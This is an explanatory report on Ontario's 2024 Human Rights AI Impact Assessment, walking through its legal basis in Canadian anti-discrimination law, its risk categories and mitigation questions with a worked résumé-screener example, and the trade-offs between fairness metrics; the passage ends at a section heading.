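# Ontario's Human Rights AI Impact Assessment of 2024

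## What the tool is, the law behind it, and who should use it

The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) is a voluntary questionnaire for checking artificial intelligence systems against Canadian anti-discrimination law. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) released it on 6 November 2024. The answers to Part A place a system in one of six categories of concern. Part B covers what the organization has done to reduce the risk. Completing the questionnaire does not protect an organization from liability.

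The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), based at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, studies legal problems and recommends changes to the law. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) is a public body established under Ontario's human rights statute. It develops policy, holds public inquiries and goes to court, according to its *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025). A separate Human Rights Tribunal decides complaints. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, the OHRC's federal counterpart, contributed to the work. In *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies* (OHRC, 2024), the LCO and OHRC called on the Ontario government, employers and everyone else with duties under human rights law to use their tool.

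Four months later, two LCO staff members, Lindsay and Thomas (2025), explained in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* how they had designed the tool and which complaints they had heard while designing it. They wrote for the LCO alone, so their answers to critics are not necessarily the OHRC's.

### Where the idea came from

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) proposed such a tool in *Accountable AI* (2022), a study of how to keep governments legally answerable when they use AI to make or assist decisions. The LCO concluded that Ontario's human rights framework, despite its strengths, was insufficient to protect people where government decisions relied on AI. It recommended a provincial strategy and listed a "made-in-Ontario AI Human Rights Impact Assessment" first among the things the strategy should address. The list also included standards of evidence for discrimination cases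 and a review of the available remedies, which a questionnaire cannot provide. By then, the three commissions had already announced a joint project on AI and human rights, on 10 December 2021.

The 2022 recommendation was about the Ontario government's own systems. The 2024 tool is also for private companies, and that broader scope affected what its makers left out.

They also saw a gap in existing assessments. On its project page, the Law Commission of Ontario says that most AI impact assessments are based on American law, European law or international "ethical AI" norms, and that many focus on privacy and data security at the expense of human rights. Lindsay and Thomas give some evidence for this. In early 2025 the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which they consider the leading Canadian example, had two questions on bias, both under data quality, though federal officials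 were then reviewing it with bias as a main concern. AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Germany, had published an assessment for public authorities that also had two questions directly on bias. Rights-based assessments existed in other countries, including the Netherlands and Australia. The LCO claims only that nobody had yet built one on Canadian human rights law.

### Three laws, and whom each one binds

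The law that applies depends on who runs the system. The Ontario Human Rights Code (the Code) covers everyone in Ontario, including public bodies and private firms, in areas such as jobs, housing, services, contracts and union membership. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and the industries it regulates, including banks, airlines and railways. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (the Charter) is part of the constitution and binds only governments. So a Toronto retailer that ranks job applicants with software must follow the Code, a bank using the same software must follow the federal Act, and an Ontario ministry must follow both the Code and the Charter.

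The Code and the Act deal with discrimination. The Charter guarantees equality in section 15, but it also protects liberty, free expression, mobility and the right to a fair trial.

All three rely on protected grounds, the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. The Code's list includes race, sex, age, disability, creed, citizenship, family status, sexual orientation and gender identity. It also includes receipt of public assistance, but only in housing, and a record of offences, but only in employment. The Charter names fewer grounds, but courts can add "analogous" ones, traits that a person cannot change or could change only through unacceptable personal sacrifice. The Supreme Court of Canada has so far recognized four: citizenship, sexual orientation, marital status, and the position of First Nations people who live off-reserve. Poverty is on neither list, so a lender's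 model that gives lower scores to people with low incomes is not discriminatory for that reason alone. But poverty often overlaps with race or disability, and when it does, the model may well be discriminatory.

Human rights law outranks ordinary statutes. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission therefore conclude that an organization cannot defend itself by arguing that privacy law kept it from finding out that its system discriminated.

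### The legal test

The main part of Part A roughly follows the order in which a tribunal would hear a complaint. The complainant has to establish an initial case of discrimination (*prima facie* discrimination), and the organization then has to justify what it did.

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the modern test for the first stage in *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012). Jeffrey Moore had severe dyslexia. His school district closed the centre that offered the intensive help he needed, so his family moved him to a private school and filed a human rights complaint. The Court held that complainants must show that they have a characteristic the law protects, that they experienced an adverse impact in an area the law covers (in this case, a public service), and that the characteristic was a factor in the impact. The last requirement is a low bar, because the characteristic need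 not be the main or only reason for the impact.

The district lost, for reasons that matter to anyone filling in an impact assessment. It cited a budget crisis, but it had kept an outdoor school that cost about as much as the centre, and it had never assessed what else it could do for pupils like Jeffrey. The Court wrote that, to decide it had no choice, the district "had at least to consider what those other choices were." The Court also refused to compare Jeffrey only with other pupils who had special needs, because a district could then abolish every special programme and avoid a finding of discrimination by treating all those pupils equally badly. A team testing an AI system can make the same mistake if it compares disabled users only with one another.

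*Moore* came from British Columbia, but Ontario's tribunal applies the same three-part test. Riverview Legal's *Systemic Discrimination (Meaning)* reproduces a 2024 decision, *Stanley v. Shanti Enterprises*, that sets out the test under the Code.

The leading authority on the second stage is the Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999), known as *Meiorin*. Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for the province for three years, to her supervisors' satisfaction, before it introduced new fitness tests. One required a 2.5-kilometre run in 11 minutes. She lost her job after missing that limit by 49.4 seconds on her fourth attempt. Between 65 and 70 percent of male applicants passed the tests on their first try, compared with 35 percent of women, and there was no credible evidence that anyone needed that level of aerobic fitness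 to do the job safely.

An employer can save such a standard, the Court held, by proving all of the following:

1. it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job;
2. it honestly believed the standard was necessary for that purpose;
3. the standard is reasonably necessary, which means that the employer cannot accommodate people like the complainant without undue hardship.

The province met the first two conditions but failed on necessity. Its researchers had measured how well a sample of people performed and used the averages as the minimum standard, without separating the women's results from the men's. A later study covered 77 male firefighters and 2 women. A machine-learning hiring model trained on a firm's past employees has much the same problem, because it reflects who has held the job rather than what the job requires.

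Accommodation means an adjustment that lets people with needs tied to a protected ground take part equally. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission give the example of an app that ranks clients by the urgency of their needs. Some people cannot use the app because of a disability, or for religious or cultural reasons, and the organization may have to offer them another way to get the service. The duty ends only at undue hardship, so the law expects organizations to bear some hardship. In *Meiorin* the Court listed cost, the interchangeability of staff and facilities, and interference with other employees' rights among the possible factors, but it left legislatures free to set their own. Under Ontario's Code the factors are cost, outside sources of funding, and health and safety. Inconvenience is not one of them, and the Court in *Meiorin* gave no weight to British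 Columbia's concern about the morale of other firefighters.

### Why intent and percentages do not settle the matter

Proving discrimination does not require showing that anyone meant to discriminate. A rule that looks neutral can still have an adverse impact, meaning a harmful effect on a protected group. The tool's example is a schedule that requires every employee to work Friday evenings, including those whose religion forbids it.

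Until 1999, Canadian courts treated openly discriminatory rules differently from neutral rules with discriminatory effects. If an employer could not justify an openly discriminatory rule, the rule could not stand. A neutral rule stayed in force, and the employer only had to make exceptions for the people it hurt. In *Meiorin*, the Supreme Court of Canada abandoned the distinction, partly because an employer with bad motives could word its rule neutrally. Removing sex from an AI model's inputs therefore does not put the model in a more lenient legal category, and a tribunal can find fault with the model itself as well as with a refusal to make an exception. An employer still cannot justify a standard it set in order to exclude people, but good intentions alone are far from enough to justify one.

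Under section 15 of the Charter, too, a person challenging a law only has to show that its purpose or effect is discriminatory. The government can then try to defend the law as a reasonable limit under section 1, which is a separate test from undue hardship. Section 15 also lets governments run programmes that help disadvantaged groups, and the Code has a similar allowance.

There is also no percentage gap at which discrimination begins. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission ask only that a disparity be significant and not merely due to chance. The cases show why a fixed figure would be a poor test. Jeffrey Moore was one pupil, and his claim depended on whether his disability was a factor in what happened to him, which no group average could have settled. In *Meiorin*, the pass rates were strong evidence, but the Court did not set a threshold at 35 percent or any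 other figure. It also warned that lawyers can make an affected group larger or smaller by redefining it. For instance, the group affected by a bank's drug tests for returning employees could be defined as all of those employees or only the few who are dependent on drugs.

The assessment sets no number that separates a gap to fix from a gap to record. This is legally sound but hard for engineers to apply. A data scientist who finds that a system approves 48 percent of men and 44 percent of women can't tell from the assessment which kind of gap this is. The two commissions add that a high-risk system should show no discrimination or bias at all, which is a fair principle but doesn't help interpret a test result. Someone with legal training has to make that judgment, which is one reason the commissions want more than engineers on the team.

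### Users, team and timing

The tool is for any organization, public or private, that designs, deploys or relies on an AI system, including both software vendors and the employers who buy their products. It was written with Ontario's laws in mind but is expected to be useful across Canada. It defines "AI system" broadly, as any algorithm, automated decision-making system or artificial intelligence system. Read literally, that includes a scoring formula in a spreadsheet. The breadth makes sense because the legal test doesn't depend on the technology used, and it was applied in Meiorin to a firefighter who lost her job after failing a timed run.

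The tool's makers recommend an assessment team with expertise in technology, law, human rights, business strategy and community advocacy. Lindsay and Thomas report that almost everyone the LCO consulted, including people from private companies, supported the principle of a mixed team. Many of them added that it was impractical to bring every kind of expert into every assessment. In response, the LCO made the mix a recommendation that organizations can adapt.

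An organization should carry out the assessment at four moments:

- when it is exploring and developing the idea for the system;
- before it makes the system available to outsiders, such as a vendor's customers;
- within 90 days of a material change to the system;
- every year, as part of regular maintenance.

Some developers objected to the earliest of these because they feared procedural demands on models they were still trying out. Lindsay and Thomas reply that developers already think about privacy long before any formal privacy assessment, and they hope for the same habit with human rights. An assessment at the idea stage can only be partial, because the questions about unequal results make sense only once there are results to examine. It is useful for considering purpose and alternatives, a step the school district in *Moore* skipped. Those questions are easiest to answer before anyone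 has built anything.

The 90-day deadline for reassessing a system after a material change is harder to defend, although Colorado's AI statute of May 2024 also requires reassessment yearly and within 90 days of a substantial change. An organization could retrain a hiring model and use it to reject applicants for almost three months before reassessing it. The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment does not define "material change", but it calls for recurring monitoring of large language models and other complex systems that regularly take in new data.

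### Is the scope too narrow?

The tool's questions are almost all about discrimination, although its title refers to human rights and its introduction names the Charter rights to liberty, expression and a fair trial. The few exceptions include two questions on children's interests and a reminder to comply with privacy law. An organization could complete the tool without examining whether its system discourages speech or denies people a fair hearing. Early in the consultations, human rights experts warned that other violations would go undetected, and Lindsay and Thomas accept that the concern is legitimate. They give the example of biometric surveillance by police, which critics see as a threat to privacy, free speech and freedom of association. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on every group could pass a test for discrimination and still deter people from attending a demonstration.

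The LCO gives four reasons for focusing the tool on discrimination. Many existing assessments already cover privacy, data quality and data security, but few treat discrimination thoroughly. A tool that tried to cover everything would be too general or too long. Freedoms such as expression, religion and association bind governments, but this tool is also for private firms. Finally, the OHRC has a mandate to address discrimination.

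The point about existing assessments is persuasive for privacy but much weaker for expression or association, which the makers don't say those assessments cover. The point about private firms explains why such questions could not apply to every user, but the makers could have added a short section for governments alone. Length and mandate are better reasons, and candid ones. For fair process, the LCO had already recommended in 2022 a separate provincial directive on automated decisions, which would deal with notice, reasons and appeals. The makers also tell users to combine the tool with other assessments. A police force or ministry would be wrong to treat it as a complete human rights review, though the title makes that an easy mistake.

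The OHRC and Ontario's privacy commissioner have since issued broader principles for AI that cover human rights, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and reliability, according to Mondaq's *Ontario's IPC and OHRC develop new guidance for responsible AI adoption*. But there is no set of questions like the tool's for assessing the rights it leaves out.

### Is it too general?

Other participants in the consultations told the LCO that one set of questions cannot suit both policing and banking, because AI raises different problems in each. They also thought the tool was too onerous for small organizations and might give an advantage to large competitors with compliance departments.

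Lindsay and Thomas answer that a single general tool is the best option for now because it gives every sector a consistent starting point to adapt. They point to Australia, where the national human rights commission and a major bank produced a version for banking, with questions about creditworthiness, product pricing and automated advice to customers. They add that the tool creates no new legal duties, since every organization must already avoid discrimination.

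The Australian example is a good answer to the complaint about sectors, but it is less reassuring for small firms because the partners in that project were a national commission and a bank. The argument from existing duties has the same limit. A ten-person company must obey the Code, but that does not help it find a human rights lawyer and a community advocate to work with its only programmer. Small firms do get some relief, because a firm can stop after the first 13 questions if its system turns out not to be high risk, and the law takes an organization's size and resources into account when it measures undue hardship. But a small recruitment agency that screens applicants with AI does not benefit from the early exit, since hiring is one of the uses that the makers single out for closer scrutiny.

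## Part A: deciding how serious the risk is

Part A consists of 26 questions and a set of rules for turning the answers into one of six categories. Some questions call for a short written answer. The ones that determine the category have boxes for "yes", "no" and "don't know".

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work. A Toronto retailer wants software to help decide which job applicants to interview. The software compares each résumé with the records of past employees to predict how well the applicant would do, then recommends some applicants to a recruiter. Before using it, the retailer tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The software selects 50% of the men and 38% of the women. It also gives lower scores to people with career gaps.

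### Purpose and alternatives (questions 1–4)

The assessment team first describes what the system does and ranks its objectives. It then identifies the people who should benefit and those who could be harmed, including by errors that nobody notices. It lists the alternatives under question 4 and explains why it prefers AI.

None of these answers affects the category. They matter later, if the organization has to justify unequal results by showing that the system meets its objectives and that no less harmful option would meet them. The retailer's main objective is to save recruiters' time, and its second is to hire people who will stay. If it ranks them in that order, it will have trouble defending the career-gap penalty, because the software can read résumés just as fast without it. The same software without the penalty is also an obvious alternative to list under question 4.

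### Use, context and population (questions 5–13)

The next nine questions determine whether the system is "high risk". The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission use this label for systems whose use or affected population makes human rights violations more likely. It is not a finding of discrimination. Questions 5–9 are about use and context:

5. Does the system make a decision, or provide information or a score that may influence one?
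6. Does it make or aid decisions in an area that human rights law covers?
7. Does it use biometric tools, such as face recognition, fingerprints or gait analysis?
8. Does it track behaviour, such as keystrokes or purchasing habits?
9. Can it influence, elicit or predict behaviour, expression and emotion on a large scale?

For question 5, a decision can be one small step in a longer process, such as a referral or ranking. Everyday aids such as text editors and navigation tools do not count. The areas in question 6 include employment, housing, education, health, policing, banking and insurance. Question 9 is aimed at social media sites, chatbots and search engines.

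| Question 5 | Questions 6–9 | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least one "yes" | May be high risk | Complete questions 10–26 |
| Yes | All "no" | Not high risk on these questions | Complete questions 10–13 |
| No | At least one "yes" | Issues could arise, but not high risk at present | Preferably continue, and monitor the system for change |
| No | All "no" | Not high risk on these questions | Complete questions 10–13 |

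A team that does not know an answer should ask colleagues and experts who do. The retailer answers "yes" to question 5, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, and "yes" to question 6, because hiring is part of employment. It answers "no" to the other three, but the two "yes" answers are enough to make the screener high risk.

Question 10 is whether the system operates in an area with past concerns about bias. In questions 11 and 12, the team describes the people the system affects. Question 13 is whether those people include a historically disadvantaged group, which the system might harm or overlook. A "yes" to either 10 or 13 makes the system high risk, and the team must then answer the remaining questions. The retailer answers "yes" to question 10 because age discrimination in job applications is one of the commissions' examples, and "yes" to question 13 because the applicants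 include women.

The English wording has a small flaw: it classes the affected population as not high risk if the answer to "questions 10 or 13" is "no", so a system with one "yes" and one "no" counts as both high risk and not high risk. The French edition, the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Évaluation de l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits de la personne* (2024), requires "no" to both, and users should follow it. For questions 6–9, users should follow the English, because the French wording mistakenly allows a single "no" to mean "not high risk".

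If a system is not high risk after question 13, the organization can stop there, though the usual reassessments still apply. Few public-facing systems will qualify, because almost any set of customers, tenants or patients includes people from a historically disadvantaged group. Software that predicts when a shop's freezers will break down could qualify.

The narrow grounds for ending the assessment at this stage fit the LCO's general view. Lindsay and Thomas argue that every AI system should undergo some human rights analysis, though not the same amount. They quote the Canadian Human Rights Commission's warning that many seemingly benign systems can together produce systemic discrimination. They also oppose exempting whole sectors, and object to the exceptions for policing and the courts in Ontario's 2024 law on public-sector AI.

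Lindsay and Thomas criticize the federal government's directive on automated decisions for leaving out biometric and behaviour-assessment systems used outside administrative decision-making, whose use they count among the most serious violations of human rights. The weight that the rules place on question 5 raises a similar problem. An employer that tracks keystrokes and answers "no" to question 5 ends up in a category labelled "low stakes", where the only advice is to monitor and reassess. Users can avoid this by reading question 5 as broadly as its wording allows. If a manager might look at the keystroke data before a performance review, the data may influence a decision, and the answer is "yes".

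### Unequal results, proxies and missing data (questions 14–19)

The team answers these questions after developers have built the system but before anyone relies on it. For question 14, the team describes the people whom the system flags or selects. For question 15, it determines whether the results differ by a protected ground, for instance because some communities are over- or under-represented. Such a difference is differential treatment, which is not yet unlawful discrimination.

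The retailer's answer to question 15 is "yes", because with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 12 percentage points. If the retailer had tested only 50 men and 50 women, and the software had picked 25 of the men and 19 of the women, the percentages would be the same, but chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The better answer would then be "don't know", followed by a larger test.

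Question 16 is about proxies, factors that stand in for a protected ground. The team finds out which factors the system relies on and how heavily, and checks whether any of them, alone or in combination, correlate with a protected ground. The two commissions give postal codes as a proxy for race, competitive sports as a proxy for men, and gaps in work experience as a proxy for women, who are more likely to take time off for childcare. So the retailer answers "yes" again, and would still do so if it deleted applicants' sex from the data.

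Question 17 is whether the system assigns people characteristics that are not explicitly in the data, or relies on a statistical model of human behaviour or a personal characteristic. The retailer's software predicts how applicants would behave at work, so the answer is "yes".

The branching rules are:

- "yes" to any of questions 15–17 means the system displays differential treatment, and the team goes to question 20;
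- "no" to all three means it does not, and the team goes to question 23;
- a team that cannot answer questions 14–17 continues with questions 18–22.

Two of these questions are hard to answer with one box. Question 16 combines "have you tested the system?" with "does it rely on factors that correlate with a protected ground?" A firm that tested its system and found no proxies would have to answer "yes" to the first part and "no" to the second. Users would do better to answer only the second part, and to tick "don't know" if they have not tested. Question 17 is too broad. Almost any machine-learning system that predicts something about people relies on a statistical model of behaviour, so even a screener that treated every group alike would count as displaying differential treatment. It is more sensible to answer "yes" only if the system infers a protected characteristic or something closely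 tied to one. The retailer might then answer "no", but its answers to questions 15 and 16 determine the result anyway.

Questions 18 and 19 are for teams with gaps in their data. An employer that never asks about religion, for example, cannot compare how its software treats people of different religions. The team records which protected grounds it can and cannot test, whether it can test combinations of grounds, and what causes the gaps. It then considers whether it could estimate the missing information reliably or start collecting it.

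The commissions describe an organization with an untestable high-risk system as being "in a precarious position". It should consider taking the same steps as if the system displayed differential treatment, and it goes on to question 20. This guidance is strict because a disparity is the worst result a test could show, so a firm gains nothing by not testing.

The order of the questions undermines this advice when an organization can test some grounds but not others. Suppose the retailer's software had selected men and women equally, but the retailer had no data on disability. If the retailer answered "no" to questions 15–17 because of the results for sex, it would skip to question 23 without recording that the disability data was missing. The safest approach is to answer questions 14–19 separately for each protected ground and to put the system in the most serious category reached for any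 ground.

### Whether the treatment is permissible (questions 20–22)

Some differential treatment is lawful. Question 20 is whether the system's purpose is to advance a historically disadvantaged group, as a special program would. If so, the treatment is probably not discrimination. The commissions' examples include a program to hire and promote women in technology. DLA Piper's *Ontario Human Rights Commission publishes Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Tool* (2025) cautions that not every initiative with such an aim is a special program under the Code. The retailer's software has no such purpose, so the retailer answers "no".

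Question 21 is whether being left out of the system's results, or being included in them, would have an adverse impact on someone's life. It covers both because a hiring system harms the applicants it leaves out, while a fraud detector harms the people it flags. A "no" means that the treatment is probably not discrimination, which is consistent with the legal test's requirement of an adverse impact. The retailer answers "yes" because the applicants it screens out lose the chance of a job.

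Question 22 is whether there is a justifiable reason for the differential treatment. The organization needs evidence that using another system, or none, would cause it undue hardship. The commissions suggest considering whether the system meets its objectives, whether the need for it outweighs the harm, and whether a different system or a method without AI would work. The retailer answers "no" because it has not tried the software without the career-gap penalty and has no evidence that doing so would be costly.

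Under question 22, however, the instructions state that if the answer is "no", "the differential treatment is likely not discrimination". This is backwards, because an organization with no justification has lost its defence. Elsewhere, the Ontario Human Rights Commission gives the example of an employer that advertises for "recent graduates", which may exclude older candidates. The employer has the opportunity to show a justifiable reason, and lacking one would hardly help its case.

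DLA Piper has already repeated the mistake, presenting the rule as the commissions' view without comment. The firm then warns that a reason that seems justifiable to a business may not satisfy a tribunal, a warning that makes sense only if "yes" is the answer that helps the business. Its lawyers also recommend getting legal advice before answering any of these three questions, and the mistake at question 22 is another reason to do so.

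### Accommodation and children (questions 23–26)

The last four questions have no boxes to tick. Team members consider whether the system is equally available, accessible and relevant to everyone, and whether they have tested access with diverse people, including those with hearing, sight and mobility disabilities. They also consider whether the system respects children's rights and interests, and whether there are processes to detect harm to children during the system's development and use. An organization that has not thought about accommodation may be violating the law, and an organization whose system affects children must consider harms and how to reduce them.

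None of these answers affects the category, although the instructions state that a system will fit a category after questions 1–26. If blind applicants cannot complete the retailer's online form, they never reach the software. Comparing the people it accepts and rejects will not reveal this problem, so the system could show no differential treatment in its results and still shut people out. Users who take the early exit skip these questions, though the duty to accommodate does not depend on whether a system is high risk. Users should answer questions 23–26 for every system and record any unmet need as a problem to fix, whatever the category.

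### The six categories

The table gives the conditions as published, including the faulty ones. In categories III–VI, "high-risk answers" means "yes" to question 5 and to at least one of questions 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 13.

| Category | Answers that lead to it | Action advised |
|---|---|---|
| I. Not high risk | "Yes" or "no" to 5; "no" to 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 13 | Reassess after a meaningful change and every year |
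| II. High risk and low stakes | "No" to 5; "yes" to at least one of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13 | Monitor for drift and for more significant uses; reassess after a material change and every year |
| III. High risk, no differential treatment | High-risk answers; "no" to 15–17; 20–22 not applicable | Make sure testing is thorough and reliable; keep testing; use the strategies in Part B |
| IV. High risk, cannot assess differential treatment | High-risk answers; "yes" to 18 | Act as if there were differential treatment; improve the assessment |
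| V. High risk, differential treatment that fits an exception | High-risk answers; "yes" to at least one of 15–17; 18–19 not applicable; "yes" to one of 20–22 | Keep auditing and monitoring; follow Part B, especially on internal procedures, explainability, data quality and consultation |
| VI. High risk, differential treatment that is unjustified or doubtful | High-risk answers; "yes" to at least one of 15–17; 18–19 not applicable; "no" to 20, 21 and 22 | Consider limiting or abandoning the system; carry out all of Part B; keep reassessing; test whether the system achieves its objectives |

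Several of these conditions do not work as written. The corrections below are this report's interpretation of the text, and the commissions have not announced them. In June 2026, the web page where the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) and the Ontario Human Rights Commission offer the tool still gave its publication date as November 2024 and listed no corrections. The French edition on the LCO's site has the same mistakes at question 22 and in categories II and V.

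Category II's conditions leave out question 10, so a system with "no" to question 5 and "yes" only to question 10 fits no category. Category I requires "no" to question 10, and the other four require "yes" to question 5. Such systems will be rare, since an area with a history of discrimination usually has disadvantaged people in it, but a text editor that landlords use to write rental listings might be one. Users should put them in category II, which already covers the other systems that raise concerns but do not influence decisions. Another weakness is that category II's conditions leave out questions 14–22, so unequal results do not affect whether a system belongs there. A team that finds unequal results in a category II system should reconsider whether "no" to question 5 was correct.

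The English instructions for category IV refer the user to the steps "outlined in category IV", which is circular. The French edition has "catégorie VI", which fits the advice to act as if the system displayed differential treatment, so English-speaking users should read the reference as category VI. The same instruction sends anyone who answered "yes" to one of questions 20–22 to category V, but this exception has a more serious problem, described next.

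Under the published rules, the retailer's screener belongs in category V. It displays differential treatment, and category V requires "yes" to only one of questions 20–22. The retailer answered "yes" only to question 21, which means the system harms people. The screener hurts women's chances of employment and has no remedial purpose or justification, yet the rules put it in the category for lawful exceptions because it is harmful. If it were harmless, all three answers would be "no" and it would belong in category VI, the most serious.

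The commissions cannot have intended this, because they describe category VI as covering systems with differential treatment and no justification for it, like the retailer's. The error arises because "yes" helps the organization at questions 20 and 22 but counts against it at question 21. A workable rule is to use category V if at least one answer is favourable ("yes" to 20, "no" to 21 or "yes" to 22), and category VI if the answers are "no", "yes" and "no" respectively. The same rule fixes the exception in category IV. The French edition does not resolve the problem, because "no" to any one of the three questions is enough for category VI there, and the screener fits both categories.

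A doubtful justification also belongs in category VI. The category's heading covers organizations that are "questioning whether it is justifiable", although its conditions don't cover an answer of "don't know". Category VI is the cautious choice until a lawyer confirms that an exception applies.

In category V, the retailer could keep using the screener while it audits and monitors the results. In category VI, it should consider limiting or abandoning the screener, and it should carry out every step in Part B. (The instructions refer to questions 1–35 of Part B, which has only 33.) The commissions describe assessment as circular, so the retailer can also remove the career-gap penalty, test the software again and return to question 14 with the new results.

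## Part B: reducing the risk, and what a finished assessment is worth

Part B has 33 questions, in four groups, about what an organization has done to prevent or reduce discrimination. Unlike Part A, it has no yes/no boxes or branching rules. The published PDF has no fields to type in, so an organization has to keep its answers somewhere else. Most questions begin with words like "Have you" or "Did you", so a bare "yes" would technically answer them. But the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission intend to suggest steps through these questions as well as ask about them, so the details of an answer matter more than the "yes".

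The category assigned in Part A determines how much of Part B applies. None of it applies to categories I and II. For category III, the commissions recommend internal procedures, transparency, data quality, consultation, metrics testing and de-biasing, but not explainability. All of Part B applies to categories IV (as corrected), V and VI, so the retailer, whose résumé screener is in category VI, should answer every question.

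### Internal procedure (questions 1–6)

The first six questions are about who is responsible. The team records how often it will review the system, who takes part, who should hear about a problem and who has the authority to fix it. Question 6 covers whether staff can raise concerns without repercussions, including whether whistleblowers are protected.

In a good answer, the retailer would name a manager who can switch the screener off, give the dates of the reviews, and tell recruiters whom to call if the software keeps rejecting mothers, since recruiters may well be the first to notice such a pattern. "HR and IT review the system regularly" covers the same topics but doesn't make anyone responsible for a specific action.

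### Disclosure, data and explainability (questions 7–20)

Questions 7–9 cover what the organization has told the people affected, what it has told the public about the system, and how much of its human rights work it has published. The commissions' long list of things to publish includes source code, the origin of the data, the weight of each factor, test results and the completed assessment.

Ontario employers already have a small duty of this kind. Under the Working for Workers Four Act, as Lindsay and Thomas note, they must disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen applicants. The rule took effect in January 2026. One sentence in the posting may satisfy the Act, but question 7 also covers whether people receive and understand the information. The retailer would do better to explain in plain language that software ranks résumés and that career gaps lower the score, and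 to tell applicants how to ask for another way to apply.

Questions 10–19 are about data, and the commissions' example under question 10 closely resembles the retailer's case. In the example, a company dominated by white men uses the records of past employees to flag résumés, and the system learns to look for more people like them. A good answer states how many of the past employees were women, older workers or people with disabilities, who rated them, and why the company originally collected the records. "We validated the data" is a poor answer, because an accurate record of who worked at the firm can still be a bad guide to who could work there.

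Several of these questions concern synthetic data, which are computer-generated records used to fill gaps or correct imbalances. Synthetic résumés from women would not help the retailer if the generator had been trained on the same biased records, so the commissions suggest comparing synthetic data with real data. Other questions deal with outdated data and privacy. Question 18, on whether the organization has a privacy officer or has consulted a privacy expert, is probably the easiest question in Part B to answer "yes" to.

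Question 20 is about explainability, which means making a system or a decision understandable to people. A ranked list of factors explains how the screener works in general, but a rejected applicant needs to know what lowered her own score. A good answer would show that the retailer can tell her she missed out on an interview because of a three-year career gap, and that it keeps records to support this. A retailer that treated the question as a formality would just attach the vendor's brochure. Explaining the penalty does not justify it, and might give her the evidence for a complaint.

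### Consultation (questions 21–26)

The consultation questions cover whom the organization spoke to, whether those people learned enough about the system to comment on it, whether they had enough time, and what happened to their feedback.

Before it buys the software, the retailer could meet parents returning to work, older job seekers and disability groups, and tell them about the career-gap penalty. A survey of current employees would be cheaper, but it would reach only people who had passed the company's hiring process. Question 26, "What did you do with the feedback you received?", is the hardest to meet with a token answer. In a good answer, the company identifies a change it made or explains why it rejected a suggestion.

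### Testing and review (questions 27–33)

Questions 27–30 cover whether the organization has tested for discrimination on protected grounds, whether an independent third party did the testing, whether anyone considered the results, and whether there is a plan to repeat it. A vendor's audit of its standard product would let the retailer answer "yes" to the first two, but it would be weak evidence of how the software treats this retailer's applicants, especially if the retailer has trained it on its own records. A good answer gives the grounds tested and those left out, the size of each group, and what changed afterwards.

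Questions 32 and 33 cover de-biasing techniques and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Deleting applicants' sex from the data might count as a de-biasing technique, but it would leave the career-gap penalty in place. The retailer should report results from before and after each change. For red-teaming, it could submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for a career gap and compare the scores. This test can help explain individual decisions, which are often the subject of human rights complaints. Group metrics cannot explain any single decision, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

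### Fairness metrics: question 31

For question 31, the organization states which fairness measure it used, why it chose that one, what the results were, and whether anything might have compromised the test. The commissions list six measures and let the organization choose.

Suppose the retailer has a smaller test set in which each applicant is already labelled "qualified" or "unqualified". It contains 200 men, of whom 100 are qualified, and 200 women, of whom 60 are qualified. The screener selects 80 qualified and 20 unqualified men, and 48 qualified and 28 unqualified women.

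| Metric | What it compares | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected (true positive rate) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate parity | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Equal odds | True and false positive rates together | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
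| Positive predictive value | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 63% | No |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected applicants who are unqualified | 80% | 90% | No |

The same screener, tested on the same applicants, passes three of the six tests and fails the other three. A retailer that ran all six and reported only equal odds would mislead its readers, even if the reported result was true. It should choose its main metric before seeing the results and report the others as well.

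The conflict follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for men and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for women. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in selection rates equals the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6) times the difference in *p* (0.2), or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the screener selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result and recommend comparing the groups' underlying rates before relying on equal selection rates.

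Improving one fairness measure can make another worse. To give women a positive predictive value of 80% while still selecting 48 qualified women, the screener would have to select 12 unqualified women instead of 28. The share of women selected would then fall from 38% to 30%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) credits Chouldechova with the general rule that equal odds and equal positive predictive value cannot both hold when the groups' underlying rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

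This problem also occurs in real systems. Bargh and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its design met a standard based on predictive value, but a later study found that it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

### Why a passing metric does not settle the legal question

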